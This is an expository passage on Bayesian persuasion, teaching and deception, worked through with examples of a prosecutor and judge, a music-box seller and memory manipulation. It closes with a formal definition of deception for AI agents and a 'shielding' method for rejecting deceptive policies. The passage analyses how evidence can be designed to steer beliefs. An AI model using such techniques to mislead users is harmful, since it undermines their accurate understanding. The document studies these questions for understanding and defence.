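A heavy penalty for lying nearly eliminates exaggeration, but it also makes the manager follow the literal meaning of the reporting language and pass its distortions on to investors. If the penalty is for deceiving instead, the manager corrects for those distortions. The manager then exaggerates more, but investors can predict the average exaggeration and subtract it.

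In the last row, a lie of a given size carries almost no penalty, and investors learn nearly everything, but only because the manager exaggerates enormously. The total penalty for that exaggeration is about 49, while raising the investors' estimate by one point is worth only 1 to the manager. Given the choice, the manager would rather not report at all. Bertomeu and Cheynel therefore favour a heavy penalty for deceiving combined with some tolerance for lying.

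Their investors know what the manager stands to gain and correct for it perfectly. The receivers in Alempaki and colleagues' experiment did not make this correction, and people like them would believe the exaggeration. Deception is also harder to establish than lying. To detect a lie, an inspector can compare a statement with the facts. In the device example, a fine for faking the tune would never affect a sender who presses only A. A fine for causing false beliefs could, but the inspector would have to find out what the learner concluded from the demonstration and whether the sender knew about B.

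## Bayesian persuasion and teaching in one model

A salesperson who hides the tune relies on customers misjudging how the salesperson picks demonstrations. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how a sender can gain even when receivers know the selection policy exactly and draw the right conclusions from it. The same model can also describe teachers.

The sender and receiver start with the same prior. Before finding out which hypothesis is true, the sender announces a selection policy, which can be any policy she likes. Once the policy has produced evidence, the sender can't change or hide that evidence. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her given her new belief. The sender chooses the policy with this response in mind.

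Because the receiver knows the policy, the sender can't push her belief in one direction on average. Her possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to her prior:

Σ P(d) × P(h | d) = P(h)

The sum runs over all the evidence d that the policy can produce. If some of it makes the receiver more confident of h, other evidence must make her less confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so every set of posteriors with the right average results from some policy.

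### The prosecutor and the judge

In the main example in "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor designs the investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask expert witnesses. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

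The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so she gives each of these 60 a probability of guilt of exactly 1/2 and convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

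The judge reaches the correct verdict for 70 of 100 defendants, convicting the 30 who are guilty and acquitting 40 of the 70 who are innocent. She would also have reached 70 correct verdicts if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. With a perfect investigation, she would have reached the correct verdict for all 100.

When the judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, and when she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Both follow from the prosecutor's aim of getting as many convictions as possible. If the investigation cleared some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could get more convictions by having it incriminate them instead. If the judge were more than 50% sure of guilt when convicting, the prosecutor could have the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people without losing any convictions.

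### The same numbers on the device

Suppose 30% of devices have only function A (h1) and the rest have both functions (h2). The sender sells separate music boxes. A customer buys one if the probability that her device can't play a tune is at least 1/2. The seller has to show A on a one-function device, but on a two-function device he can choose how often to show A and how often to show B:

| Chance of showing A when both work | Customers who see A | Their belief in "only A" | Customers who buy | Customers who choose correctly |
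|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always shows A) | 100% | 0.30 | 0% | 70% |
| 1/2 (picks a working function at random) | 65% | 0.46 | 0% | 70% |
| 3/7 (persuades) | 60% | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 1/5 | 44% | 0.68 | 44% | 86% |
| 0 (shows B whenever it works) | 30% | 1.00 | 30% | 100% |

The persuader shows B slightly more often than someone who picks at random, even though every demonstration of B loses a sale. Without those demonstrations, a demonstration of A wouldn't convince anyone to buy.

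### Finding the best policy

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to graph the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the music-box seller, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 for beliefs of 1/2 or more. A policy that leads to one of two beliefs gives the seller an average of the payoffs at those beliefs, which lies on the straight line between the two points on the graph.

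The best possible average is the height, at the prior, of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph. The string's line is called the concave envelope. Here it rises straight from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, then stays flat. At a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, which is the share of customers who buy. The best policy produces the two beliefs at the ends of the sloping part, 0 and 1/2. They must average to 0.3, so the seller needs the first 40% of the time and the second 60%.

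| Prior for "only A" | Sales with no evidence | Sales with full disclosure | Sales with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 45% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Once the prior reaches 1/2, customers buy without any evidence, and the seller does best by telling them nothing.

### Commitment and cheap talk

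The seller's policy works only if he is bound to it. When he has a two-function device, he would rather show A. If customers know that nothing stops him, they expect him to show A every time, so their belief stays at 0.3 and nobody buys.

Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, need no proof and come from a sender who has made no commitment. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, describe it as the counterpart of persuasion for a sender who can't commit. They point out that if a prosecutor claimed "guilty" in every case, a rational judge would ignore the word and rely on her prior. If the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, cheap talk can't help, because he would always use whichever word made the judge more likely to convict.

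Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real senders are often bound to a policy. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. A customer who tries a limited version of a program sees the evidence for herself, so the company can't alter it afterwards. Even when a sender can't commit to a policy, Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution gives an upper limit on what the sender could gain by communicating.

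Repeated dealings can partly replace commitment. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a receiver who doesn't know the sender's policy and learns from experience how to respond to each kind of evidence. They assume only that the receiver has low regret, meaning that over many rounds she does almost as well as if she had used the best fixed response to each kind of evidence from the start. If her total regret after T rounds is R, a sender who uses one policy throughout can get within order √(R/T) of the best result possible with commitment. This gap shrinks to zero as long as regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

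A sender who builds trust and then exploits it may do no better than one who commits to the best policy. Suppose customers buy after seeing A as long as A has meant "only A" at least half the time so far. For the first 400 devices, the seller shows B on every two-function device, so customers see A only on the 120 one-function devices and are right to buy each time. He then shows A on every device. Only 30% of these later customers are right to buy, and after 300 more devices, A's record has fallen to one half. By then, 420 of the 700 customers have bought, which is 60%, the same share as if he had committed to the best policy.

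In some other persuasion problems, this kind of timing does help the sender. Lin and Chen show that a sender can do much better than the committed result against receivers who favour whichever action has the best average record. A more careful learner also checks, for each action, whether she would have done better by replacing it with another every time she took it. Even a sender who changes policies and knows exactly how she learns can't gain much more than the committed result from such a learner.

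### When the sender is a teacher

Changing only the sender's payoff turns the persuader into a teacher. Suppose the sender gets 1 when the customer makes the right choice, whichever choice that is. If the customer believes "only A" with probability p, she chooses correctly with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The graph of the sender's expected payoff against p is now a V, with a height of 1 at both ends and 1/2 in the middle. A string stretched over it is flat at 1, so the best policy at every prior is to lead the customer to certainty by showing B whenever it works.

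This is an instance of a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. More informative evidence can't make a rational receiver's decisions worse on average, because she can always ignore the extra information. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) cites Blackwell's result as the reason that, in standard economics, a well-intentioned adviser should always tell the whole truth.

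The result assumes that the teacher can reveal everything and that the learner can take it in without effort. A teacher who can show only three cards, or one necklace of ten beads, has to choose what to show even if she has nothing to hide. Most models of teaching are about how to make that choice.

Full disclosure also doesn't prove that the sender shares the receiver's interests. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who can fund a study for a politician, who will then choose the policy that seems best for society. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the one that really is best for society and a fixed extreme one. The lobbyist does best by funding a study that reveals everything if the weight on the best policy is above 1/2, and by funding no study if it is below 1/2. This doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed policy is, because its extremity doesn't affect how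 much the lobbyist gains from a better-informed politician.

Computer scientists have used the persuasion model for senders that are meant to help. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to choose hints that would help larger models give better answers. With GPT-2 choosing the hints, the larger models improved by an average of 16.1% on mathematics and 13.7% on programming.

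### Learners who find attention costly

A teacher who wants the learner to decide well may have reason to withhold information if paying attention takes effort. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, study a sender who cares how good the receiver's decisions are but not how much effort they take. The receiver can ignore any part of what the sender provides. They prove that full information is always best when there is only one issue to learn about, but not always when there are several. On the device, the only issue is whether B works, so the teacher should always show B when it does.

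The same three economists work through a case with three possibilities in *Optimal Attention Management* (2020). A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each statement is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number a from −1 to 1 and scores 4 − (a − θ)², where θ is the correct answer. His effort is κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after studying, so a high κ means learning is hard for him.

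Suppose the three kinds of statement are equally common. If κ is below 1/2, a student who receives all the answers learns them all. If κ is between 1/2 and 2, he finds it worthwhile to learn only whether each statement leans towards true or false. He lumps half of the uncertain statements in with the true ones and half with the false ones, answers 2/3 or −2/3 every time, and scores 3.78 on average. The teacher can improve on this by simplifying the lesson:

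| Difficulty of learning (κ) | Best lesson | Average score | Average score with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Give all the answers | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | Call 14% of the true and false statements uncertain | 3.91 | 3.78 |
| 1.2 | Call all the uncertain statements true | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| 1.8 | Call 79% of the uncertain statements true and the rest false | 3.79 | 3.78 |
| 2.5 | Nothing helps | 3.33 | 3.33 |

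At κ = 0.7, the teacher labels some clear cases "uncertain". This makes the "uncertain" group less distinctive, so the student needs less effort to keep it apart from the others and now finds that effort worthwhile. He knows the teacher's policy, so when she calls a statement uncertain, he believes there is only a 79% chance that it is. He therefore isn't misled by her wrong labels, but a student who took them literally would be overconfident.

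Such a policy may also require commitment. In their slides for *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (2019), Bloedel and Segal note that even a sender who shares the receiver's preferences benefits from being able to commit, because the sender would otherwise exaggerate. In a related model summarised in UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, the sender also shares the receiver's preferences. In extreme cases, where the right action is clear but a mistake would be most serious, this sender recommends an action without giving details, so that the receiver pays more attention to the cases in between.

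Limited attention can also help a self-interested sender. *Attention Manipulation* (2017) describes sellers who must tell the truth but can still effectively hide information that would put buyers off. The teacher and the seller both take advantage of limited attention, so withholding information for this reason doesn't show whose interests the sender is serving.

### Learners whose feelings depend on what they believe

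Blackwell's result assumes that people value information only for making better decisions, but they also care about what they know. A patient choosing a treatment may dread learning the odds of survival. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) show that if a receiver dislikes information but needs it to act well, the best policy is simply to recommend an action. They also find that someone who struggles with temptation shouldn't know what they are missing. For instance, a parent at bedtime might show a child the device's light but not mention the tune.

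To follow this advice, the sender has to know how the receiver feels about knowing, which the receiver's choices may not reveal. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* concludes that the usual kind of utility function, which economists infer from people's choices, can't determine how much a policy maker should tell a citizen. Someone who withholds bad news to spare another person's feelings may therefore be mistaken about those feelings.

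### Learners who update wrongly

Many people change their minds less than Bayes' rule requires. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2026) model the new belief as α times the old belief plus (1 − α) times the belief that Bayes' rule would give, so a larger α means a smaller change in belief.

In one of their examples, two states are equally likely, and the receiver can bet on either one or not bet. A correct bet pays 1 and a wrong one loses 2, so she should bet only if she is at least 2/3 sure. Suppose α is 0.8 and a benevolent sender proves which state is true. The receiver's belief in that state rises only to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so she doesn't bet. If the sender repeats the proof, her belief rises to 0.68 and she bets.

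When the sender and receiver want the same thing, repetition can bring the result as close as they like to what a fully informed person would achieve. Azrieli and Das prove that repetition improves on the best single message whenever that message falls short of this result. This sender therefore repeats the evidence instead of withholding any. But if the sender can send only one message, full disclosure isn't always best for a receiver who updates wrongly.

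A persuader can exploit the same bias. Suppose 25% of defendants are guilty, the judge convicts at a belief of 1/2, and α is 0.5. The prosecutor's best single investigation leads to convictions in a third of cases, compared with half for a judge who follows Bayes' rule. But even after conclusive proof of innocence, this judge still gives guilt a probability of 12.5%. The prosecutor can therefore keep ordering tests that each have a small chance of wrongly pointing to guilt, until enough of them do to secure a conviction. Azrieli and Das show that a prosecutor can never secure convictions in more than 62.5% of cases this way. A judge who followed Bayes' rule would ignore the extra tests because she would already be certain of innocence.

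### Is the persuaded judge wronged?

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has little reason to object if the test is whether her beliefs match the evidence. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. Of the defendants she thinks are as likely to be guilty as not, half are guilty. She is also no worse off than she would be without the investigation, since she could ignore its results. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets in real life, those people may not be fully rational.

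On the other hand, the investigation doesn't make the judge any more accurate. She is right 70% of the time with or without it, while a neutral investigator with the same powers could have made her right every time. The prosecutor chose tests whose errors would favor conviction. Whether this wrongs her depends on whether it is fairer to compare her situation with having no evidence or with having the evidence she could have had. The fair comparison may depend on the sender's role. People expect a public prosecutor to help the court find the truth, but they don't expect as much from someone selling music boxes.

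The judge's accuracy also doesn't measure how her mistakes affect the defendants. If she acquits everyone, she makes 30 mistakes per 100 defendants, all of them guilty people who go free. With the prosecutor's investigation, she also makes 30 mistakes, but all of them are innocent people she convicts. Her beliefs are equally accurate for both groups of defendants, but the innocent have good reason to object.

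The judge could get better evidence by setting a higher threshold for conviction. If she convicted only when she thought the probability of guilt was at least 3/4, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead to 40 convictions, 10 of them wrong. With a threshold of 9/10, there would be about 33 convictions, 3 of them wrong, and she would judge nearly 97% of defendants correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if both sides could commit completely, the judge could force full disclosure by promising to acquit whenever she had any doubt. In the original example, she gains nothing because only the prosecutor can commit to a policy.

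An investor in an example by Dughmi and Xu is in a similar position, although the adviser may have better motives. The investor chooses between two stocks, each equally likely to be poor, moderate or volatile. These types have short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2 respectively, but only a moderate stock does well in the long term. The investor cares only about short-term returns, while the adviser cares only about long-term ones. With full information, the investor picks a volatile stock whenever there is one, and ends up with a moderate stock a third of the time.

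The adviser can instead recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise recommend either stock at random. The investor follows this advice because a moderate stock returns slightly more on average than one that is equally likely to be poor or volatile. The investor now gets a moderate stock 5/9 of the time, but the average short-term return falls from about 1.44 with full information to about 1, the average from picking at random. Judged by short-term returns, which are what the investor cares about, the advice is almost worthless. Whether it is still good advice depends on whether the investor ought to care about long-term returns.

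### Offering an interpretation

In all these models, the sender supplies new evidence. A sender can also change how people interpret evidence they already have. The economists Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) studied this kind of persuasion. Leung (2026) explains in *Memory Manipulation* that they treat a narrative as a model that people use to interpret data.

Suppose a customer gives "only A" a probability of 1/2 and has watched someone press A three times. If she thinks the presses were random, her belief stays at 1/2. The music-box seller then tells her that the person was demonstrating everything the device does. If she accepts this, she becomes certain that B does nothing, although she has seen nothing new. The seller's explanation is tempting because three random presses would all land on A only one time in eight.

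This kind of persuasion can break the rule that beliefs must average to the prior. Suppose the presses are random, and the seller offers his explanation only when all three are of A. In the other seven of eight cases, the customer sees someone press B and learns that the presses are random, so her belief in "only A" stays at 1/2. Her average belief in "only A" is then 7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1, or about 56%. The seller gains only if she accepts his explanation without asking why he offered it, because a customer who knew that he chose it after seeing the presses would be less trusting.

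### Changing what people remember

Leung models a persuader who influences which memories a receiver recalls. An advertisement, for instance, may remind people of their good experiences with a product but not their bad ones. The receiver knows this is happening and corrects for it by Bayes' rule, so the persuader can't change the receiver's average belief.

In Leung's simplest example, a person has one memory, which favours either the persuader's view or the opposite one. Suppose the two views are equally likely to be true, and the memory favours the true one 80% of the time. Normally, the person recalls it half the time. The persuader raises this to 90% for a favourable memory and lowers it to 10% for an unfavourable one:

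| What the person recalls | How often, normally | Belief, normally | How often, with manipulation | Belief, with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable memory | 25% | 0.80 | 45% | 0.80 |
| An unfavourable memory | 25% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.26 |

The manipulation backfires on people who recall nothing, because they reason that a favourable memory would probably have come to mind if they had one. The average belief is 0.5 in both cases, but more people now end up at 0.8. That helps a persuader who needs people to be fairly sure before they act, as a company does when its product is expensive.

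People with many memories can become confident of something false. They don't know how many memories they have failed to recall, so they correct for the number they expect. Suppose people have ten relevant memories on average, following a Poisson distribution, and the persuader's view is false. The correction lowers the log-odds of that view by 4.8, however many memories come to mind. Each memory a person actually has raises the log-odds by about 0.14 on average, because the person is more likely to recall the favourable ones. Around 35 memories are enough to cancel the correction, and someone with 70 would typically be 99% sure of the false view.

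Hardly anyone would have 70 memories if the average were ten. Since people in this model correct for the manipulation by Bayes' rule, at least 99% of those who are 99% sure must be right. The danger is to the few people who have much more experience than they realise. Leung cites a field experiment in which people aged 65 and over made up 5% of a retailer's customers but accounted for 40% of the effect of its advertising. This fits the prediction that manipulation works best on people with many memories, but age is only a rough guide to how much someone remembers about a product, and older customers may differ from younger ones in other ways.

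## Tests on the outcome: true belief, tracking the truth and the learner's interests

The same mathematics describes the teacher and the music-box seller, so something else must distinguish teaching from manipulation. One possibility is the outcome for the learner, who may end up closer to the truth or further from it, and better or worse off.

### Believing the truth

Under the accuracy test, influence is teaching if it raises the learner's belief in whatever is true. If t is the true hypothesis and d is the evidence, the condition is:

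P(t | d) > P(t)

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, many philosophers are attracted to the idea that rules for forming beliefs are good because they help people form accurate ones. The reference to accuracy matters because evidence can change someone's beliefs a great deal without making them more accurate. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* uses a measure that depends only on how much the listener's beliefs change, so a convincing lie can score as high as a convincing truth.

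The main counterexample to the true-belief test is a lucky propagandist who wants everyone to believe that the two-button device has only one function, so he always demonstrates button A. A trusting learner at first gives "only A" a probability of 1/2, then becomes certain of it. If B happens to do nothing, the probability the learner gives the truth has doubled, as it would with a good teacher. But the propagandist never checked B, and he would have given the same demonstration if B played a tune.

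A defender of the accuracy test could reply that it should apply to the sender's policy over many devices. If half of all devices have one function, the propagandist leaves the average belief in the truth at 1/2, so he fails the test. This version is also fairer to honest senders. An honest sender who picks at random from the working functions will sometimes show A on a two-function device, which lowers the learner's belief in the truth from 1/2 to 1/3, but the average over all devices rises to 2/3.

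The reply fails if the facts usually suit the propagandist. When 90% of devices have one function, his demonstrations raise a learner's average belief in the truth from 1/2 to 0.9. He does harm only if the learner already knew the 90% figure, because the learner then becomes certain and is wrong one time in ten, which raises the average squared error from 0.09 to 0.10. A propagandist can therefore pass the accuracy test by targeting people who are less confident than the facts warrant.

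### Following the truth wherever it leads

The tracking test requires the sender's target to vary with the truth. Let g(h) be the hypothesis the sender wants the learner to believe when h is true. A teacher has g(h) = h for every h. The propagandist has g(h) = h1 ("only A") even when h2 ("both") is true. A misleader who wants the learner to be wrong has g(h1) = h2 and g(h2) = h1.

An observer can look for the target by changing the fact and seeing whether the evidence changes. If someone repairs a broken button B, a teacher who knows about the repair starts showing B, while the propagandist keeps showing A. The evidence also has to change in the right direction. A misleader who can make claims without proof might say "both" whenever only A works and "only A" whenever both do. These claims change whenever the facts do, but a listener who trusts them ends up with a false belief each time.

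Evidence can also follow the truth when the target doesn't, as with the salesperson who always wants customers to believe "both" but can't fake the tune:

| Sender | If only A works | If both work | Does the evidence follow the fact? | Does the target follow the sender's own belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher who knows the device | Shows A | Shows B | Yes | Yes |
| Propagandist for "only A" | Shows A | Shows A | No | No |
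| Salesperson for "both" | Shows A | Shows B | Yes | No |
| Misleader | Shows A | Shows A | No | In reverse |
| Teacher who has never discovered B | Shows A | Shows A | No | Yes |

For now, this salesperson's customers learn as much as a teacher's pupils, but they would stop learning if the salesperson found a way to fake the tune. A careful observer would therefore also want to know what the salesperson would do with more freedom.

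Real senders often have mixed motives. Barnett and colleagues model a speaker who wants the listener to know the true state w but also has an agenda, which is to make the listener believe w\*. The speaker chooses each utterance u with probability proportional to exp(αU), where:

U = ln P(w | u) + β × ln P(w\* | u)

The probabilities are those of a listener who takes evidence at face value, and β is the strength of the agenda. Suppose both buttons work, the agenda is "only A", and a listener who hears the tune still sees a 1% chance that B didn't cause it. With α at 1, the speaker demonstrates B 66% of the time if β is 0, 57% if β is 0.1 and only 4% if β is 1. Tracking therefore comes in degrees, and a critic has to decide how much of it a speaker owes the listener.

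The teacher who has never discovered B fails if the test varies the fact, because she shows A either way. She passes if the test varies her belief, because she would show B if she knew about it. A learner deciding how much to believe needs the first version, which shows whether the evidence changes with the facts. The second version helps in deciding whether to blame the teacher, because it shows whether her target changes with her beliefs. Belief matters here as it does in lying, where a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

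But a sender can pass a test based on belief by staying ignorant. A seller who avoids pressing B can sincerely say that he knows of only one function. Heidenreich also describes what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", where the speaker has no belief either way, as when an estate agent says that previous tenants were satisfied, though he never knew them. The test therefore has to cover how the sender looks for the truth as well as how he passes it on.

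The test for tracking the truth should apply to everyone who shapes the message. A museum guide who recites a script would say the same thing if the facts changed, but the curator would rewrite the script, so the guide and curator should be tested together. The fact that 7 is prime can't change, so for an arithmetic teacher the test can instead vary what she has reason to believe, by supposing that she finds an error in a proof she teaches.

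### Making the learner better off

True beliefs are usually useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of local geography, which helps people get to work on time. The interest test judges influence by this kind of benefit, measured by the learner's own values. Let u be the learner's utility, a₁ the action she takes after the evidence and a₀ the action she would have taken without it. The condition is:

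E[u(a₁, t)] > E[u(a₀, t)]

The average has to be taken over the facts, or the best available estimate of them, and not over the beliefs the sender has just produced. Suppose a music box costs $6 and is worth $10 to people whose device can't play a tune, but nothing to anyone else. A customer who is certain of "only A" expects to gain $4 by buying one. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* defines the value of a belief as the highest utility its holder can expect from any action. By that measure, the customer's belief is worth $4 even if B actually plays a tune and she loses $6 by buying the box.

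The interest test doesn't rule out the lucky propagandist either, since a customer whose device really has one function gains $4 from the demonstration. Some true lessons also fail the test. A historian who shows an admirer that a childhood hero was a fraud may only make the admirer sadder, without improving any decision, but few people would call this manipulation.

### When a falsehood is more useful than the truth

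The accuracy and interest tests conflict when a false belief leads to a better choice. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, studied how people handle such conflicts. In their game, a guide helps a tourist who is about to pick one of three mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its pattern, which only the guide knows. The guide can tell the tourist the value of one feature. In the model, the guide's utility is:

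U = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × truthfulness

Truthfulness is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Relevance is the average value of the mushroom the tourist then picks. A guide cares only about truthfulness when λ is 0 and only about relevance when it is 1.

Suppose green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid pattern 0 and stripes −1. The patch has a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). The tourist believes the guide, assumes that every other feature is worth 0, and picks each mushroom with probability proportional to exp(its estimated value):

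| Statement | True? | Average value of the tourist's choice | Guide's utility at λ = 0.55 | Guide's utility at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is worth 2" | Yes | −0.67 | 0.08 | −0.25 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | Yes | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| "Spots are worth 2" | No | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.10 |

The exaggeration about spots helps the tourist most, because it makes the best mushroom stand out. The statement about green is true but useless, since no mushroom in the patch is green. At λ = 0.55 the guide prefers the statement about green to the exaggeration, and at λ = 0.75 the guide prefers the exaggeration. At both values the guide prefers the true statement about spots to either.

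Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, part of a software library of linguistic models, lists the weights on relevance rather than truth that best fitted people's choices. For people with no special instructions, the weight was 0.55 when they could choose among 30 statements and 0.75 in a second experiment, where they had to decide whether to make a given statement or stay silent. Instructions to favour truth lowered the two weights to 0.35 and 0.15, and instructions to favour relevance raised them to 0.85 and 0.90.

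Sumers and colleagues conclude that people weigh truth against usefulness by degrees, and that neither always takes priority. The second experiment shows this most clearly because it set the two against each other. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) point out in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* that the 30 statements in the first task always included one that was both true and helpful. In the second experiment, people given no special instructions were more willing to make a false statement the more helpful it was.

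The exaggeration is useful partly because the game ends after one choice. Suppose the tourist next has to choose between a blue spotted mushroom (worth −1) and a red solid one (worth 0). The tourist picks the worse mushroom 73% of the time after the true statement about spots and 88% of the time after the exaggeration. A guide who can't foresee a learner's later decisions therefore has a practical reason to tell the truth, even if only the learner's interests matter.

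White lies are a more familiar case. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* models a speaker who wants both to inform the listener and to be kind. In its experiments, the kindness of a remark doesn't depend on what is true, so a speaker who wanted only to be kind would say the same pleasant thing about good and bad work and fail the tracking test. But polite people usually leave some clue. A listener who hears "not terrible" can guess that the speaker is being kind and that the true rating is low.

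Whether a white lie serves the listener depends on what the listener wants. Praise for a bad novel may please an author who writes for fun, but could harm an author who is about to give up a job to write full time.

Placebos raise a harder problem, because the false belief itself may produce the benefit. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a sugar pill and calls it a painkiller, and the patient's pain eases because she expects it to. The doctor fails the accuracy test, and passes the interest test only if the relief matters more to the patient than being deceived. Asking her about this particular pill could ruin its effect, so the doctor has to guess, and has a motive to guess that she wouldn't mind.

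### Simplifications that lead towards the truth

Teachers who present Newtonian mechanics as correct would fail a strict accuracy test, since a pupil who becomes certain of a false theory gives the true one a probability of zero. They would do better on a test of the pupil's predictions, because a pupil who used to think that moving objects need a constant push will make far better predictions after learning Newtonian mechanics. Newton's formula for momentum is only 0.5% too low at a tenth of the speed of light, although it gives half the correct value at 87% of that speed.

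Such teachers also pass the tracking test, because they would teach different simplifications if the world worked differently. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that they can give genuine understanding by highlighting features they share with the real thing. The ideal gas, for instance, has molecules that take up no space, but it helps people understand how pressure depends on temperature.

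People can use such a model as a premise for certain purposes without believing it. A pupil who hears "let's treat the molecules as points" forms no false belief, but one who hears that electrons circle the nucleus like planets may believe it for life if they drop physics before the next course. This probably won't matter to a future accountant, but it could to someone who later tries to teach themselves chemistry. A simplification is therefore easier to defend if the teacher labels it as one, or can expect the pupil to stay long enough to learn the correction.

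Some lessons use errors that the teacher clearly labels, such as the robots' wrong routes in Narayan's experiment. These routes were based on the most common mistakes learners made in an earlier study. A taxi that drove through mud would have taught people that the penalty for mud was smaller than it really was if the route had not been labelled as wrong. The label made the route a warning against that belief.

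Labelling an error makes the lesson honest but doesn't guarantee that it works. In a study of Narayan's six hypotheses, 30 of the 39 participants came back for a second test a day or so after the first. Those who had corrected errors got slightly better between the tests while the control group got worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results supported none of the hypotheses.

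### A definition of deception for causal games

Ward and colleagues combined conditions on belief and intention in a formal definition of deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain it using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and players' decisions affect one another and each player's payoff. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

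1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition uses behaviour to determine what an agent believes and intends, so it can apply to software as well as people. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ was false. S intends an outcome if the outcome explains S's choice of policy. Roughly, this means S would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

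In their main example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an enemy who sees which it does wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The enemy attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army therefore gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends.

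The enemy then holds off, as it would if it had seen that the army was strong. If the enemy were never going to attack, a weak army would rather retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. The army also knows that it is weak, so all three conditions hold.

A music-box seller who shows only A on a two-function device also meets the definition of deception, as long as the customer buys because of the demonstration and would not have bought after hearing the tune. The teacher who has never discovered B doesn't deceive anyone, because she believes what her learner comes to believe. The lucky propagandist doesn't deceive a learner whose device has one function, because the learner's belief is true, but the same policy deceives people whose device has two. The definition therefore identifies particular deceptions, but not unreliable senders who happen to be right.

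It also treats belief as all or nothing. Since strong and weak armies both defend, an enemy who reasons by Bayes' rule still gives "strong" a probability of 0.9 after seeing an army defend, the same as before. The weak army has kept the enemy from learning something, but hasn't made the enemy more confident of a falsehood. Heidenreich notes that some philosophers count this as deception, since a deceiver can maintain a false belief as well as create one. By the same standard, the judge in the prosecutor example falsely "believes" in the guilt of each innocent person she convicts, although she considers the odds even.

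The definition requires S to intend T's decision, but not to intend T's false belief. Suppose a parent shows a child only the light at bedtime, to keep the child from playing the tune, and the child concludes that B is broken. The definition counts this as deception even if the parent wanted only a quiet evening. It doesn't cover a sender who only keeps someone undecided, or a false belief that makes no difference to any decision in the game. It also doesn't require the deception to harm T, so a doctor who gives a placebo and a fraudster can both meet it.

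One way to prevent deception is to train a program as if its actions had no influence on the other player, but Sahbane and colleagues point out that this also prevents teaching. In their second game, S sees which of three numbers has come up and T has to bet on it. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten S can gain more when T is wrong. A deceptive S therefore reports the true number only 90% of the time. With the influence removed, S learns nothing useful and T can only guess, so T is right one time in three and does worse than with the deceptive S.

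Their alternative, called shielding, checks each new policy against the definition and rejects it if it is deceptive. In both games it produced the best honest policy, which in the second game tells T the right number every time. The check covers every possible situation, which is feasible in games this small but might not be in realistic ones.

### Controlling evidence for the learner's own good

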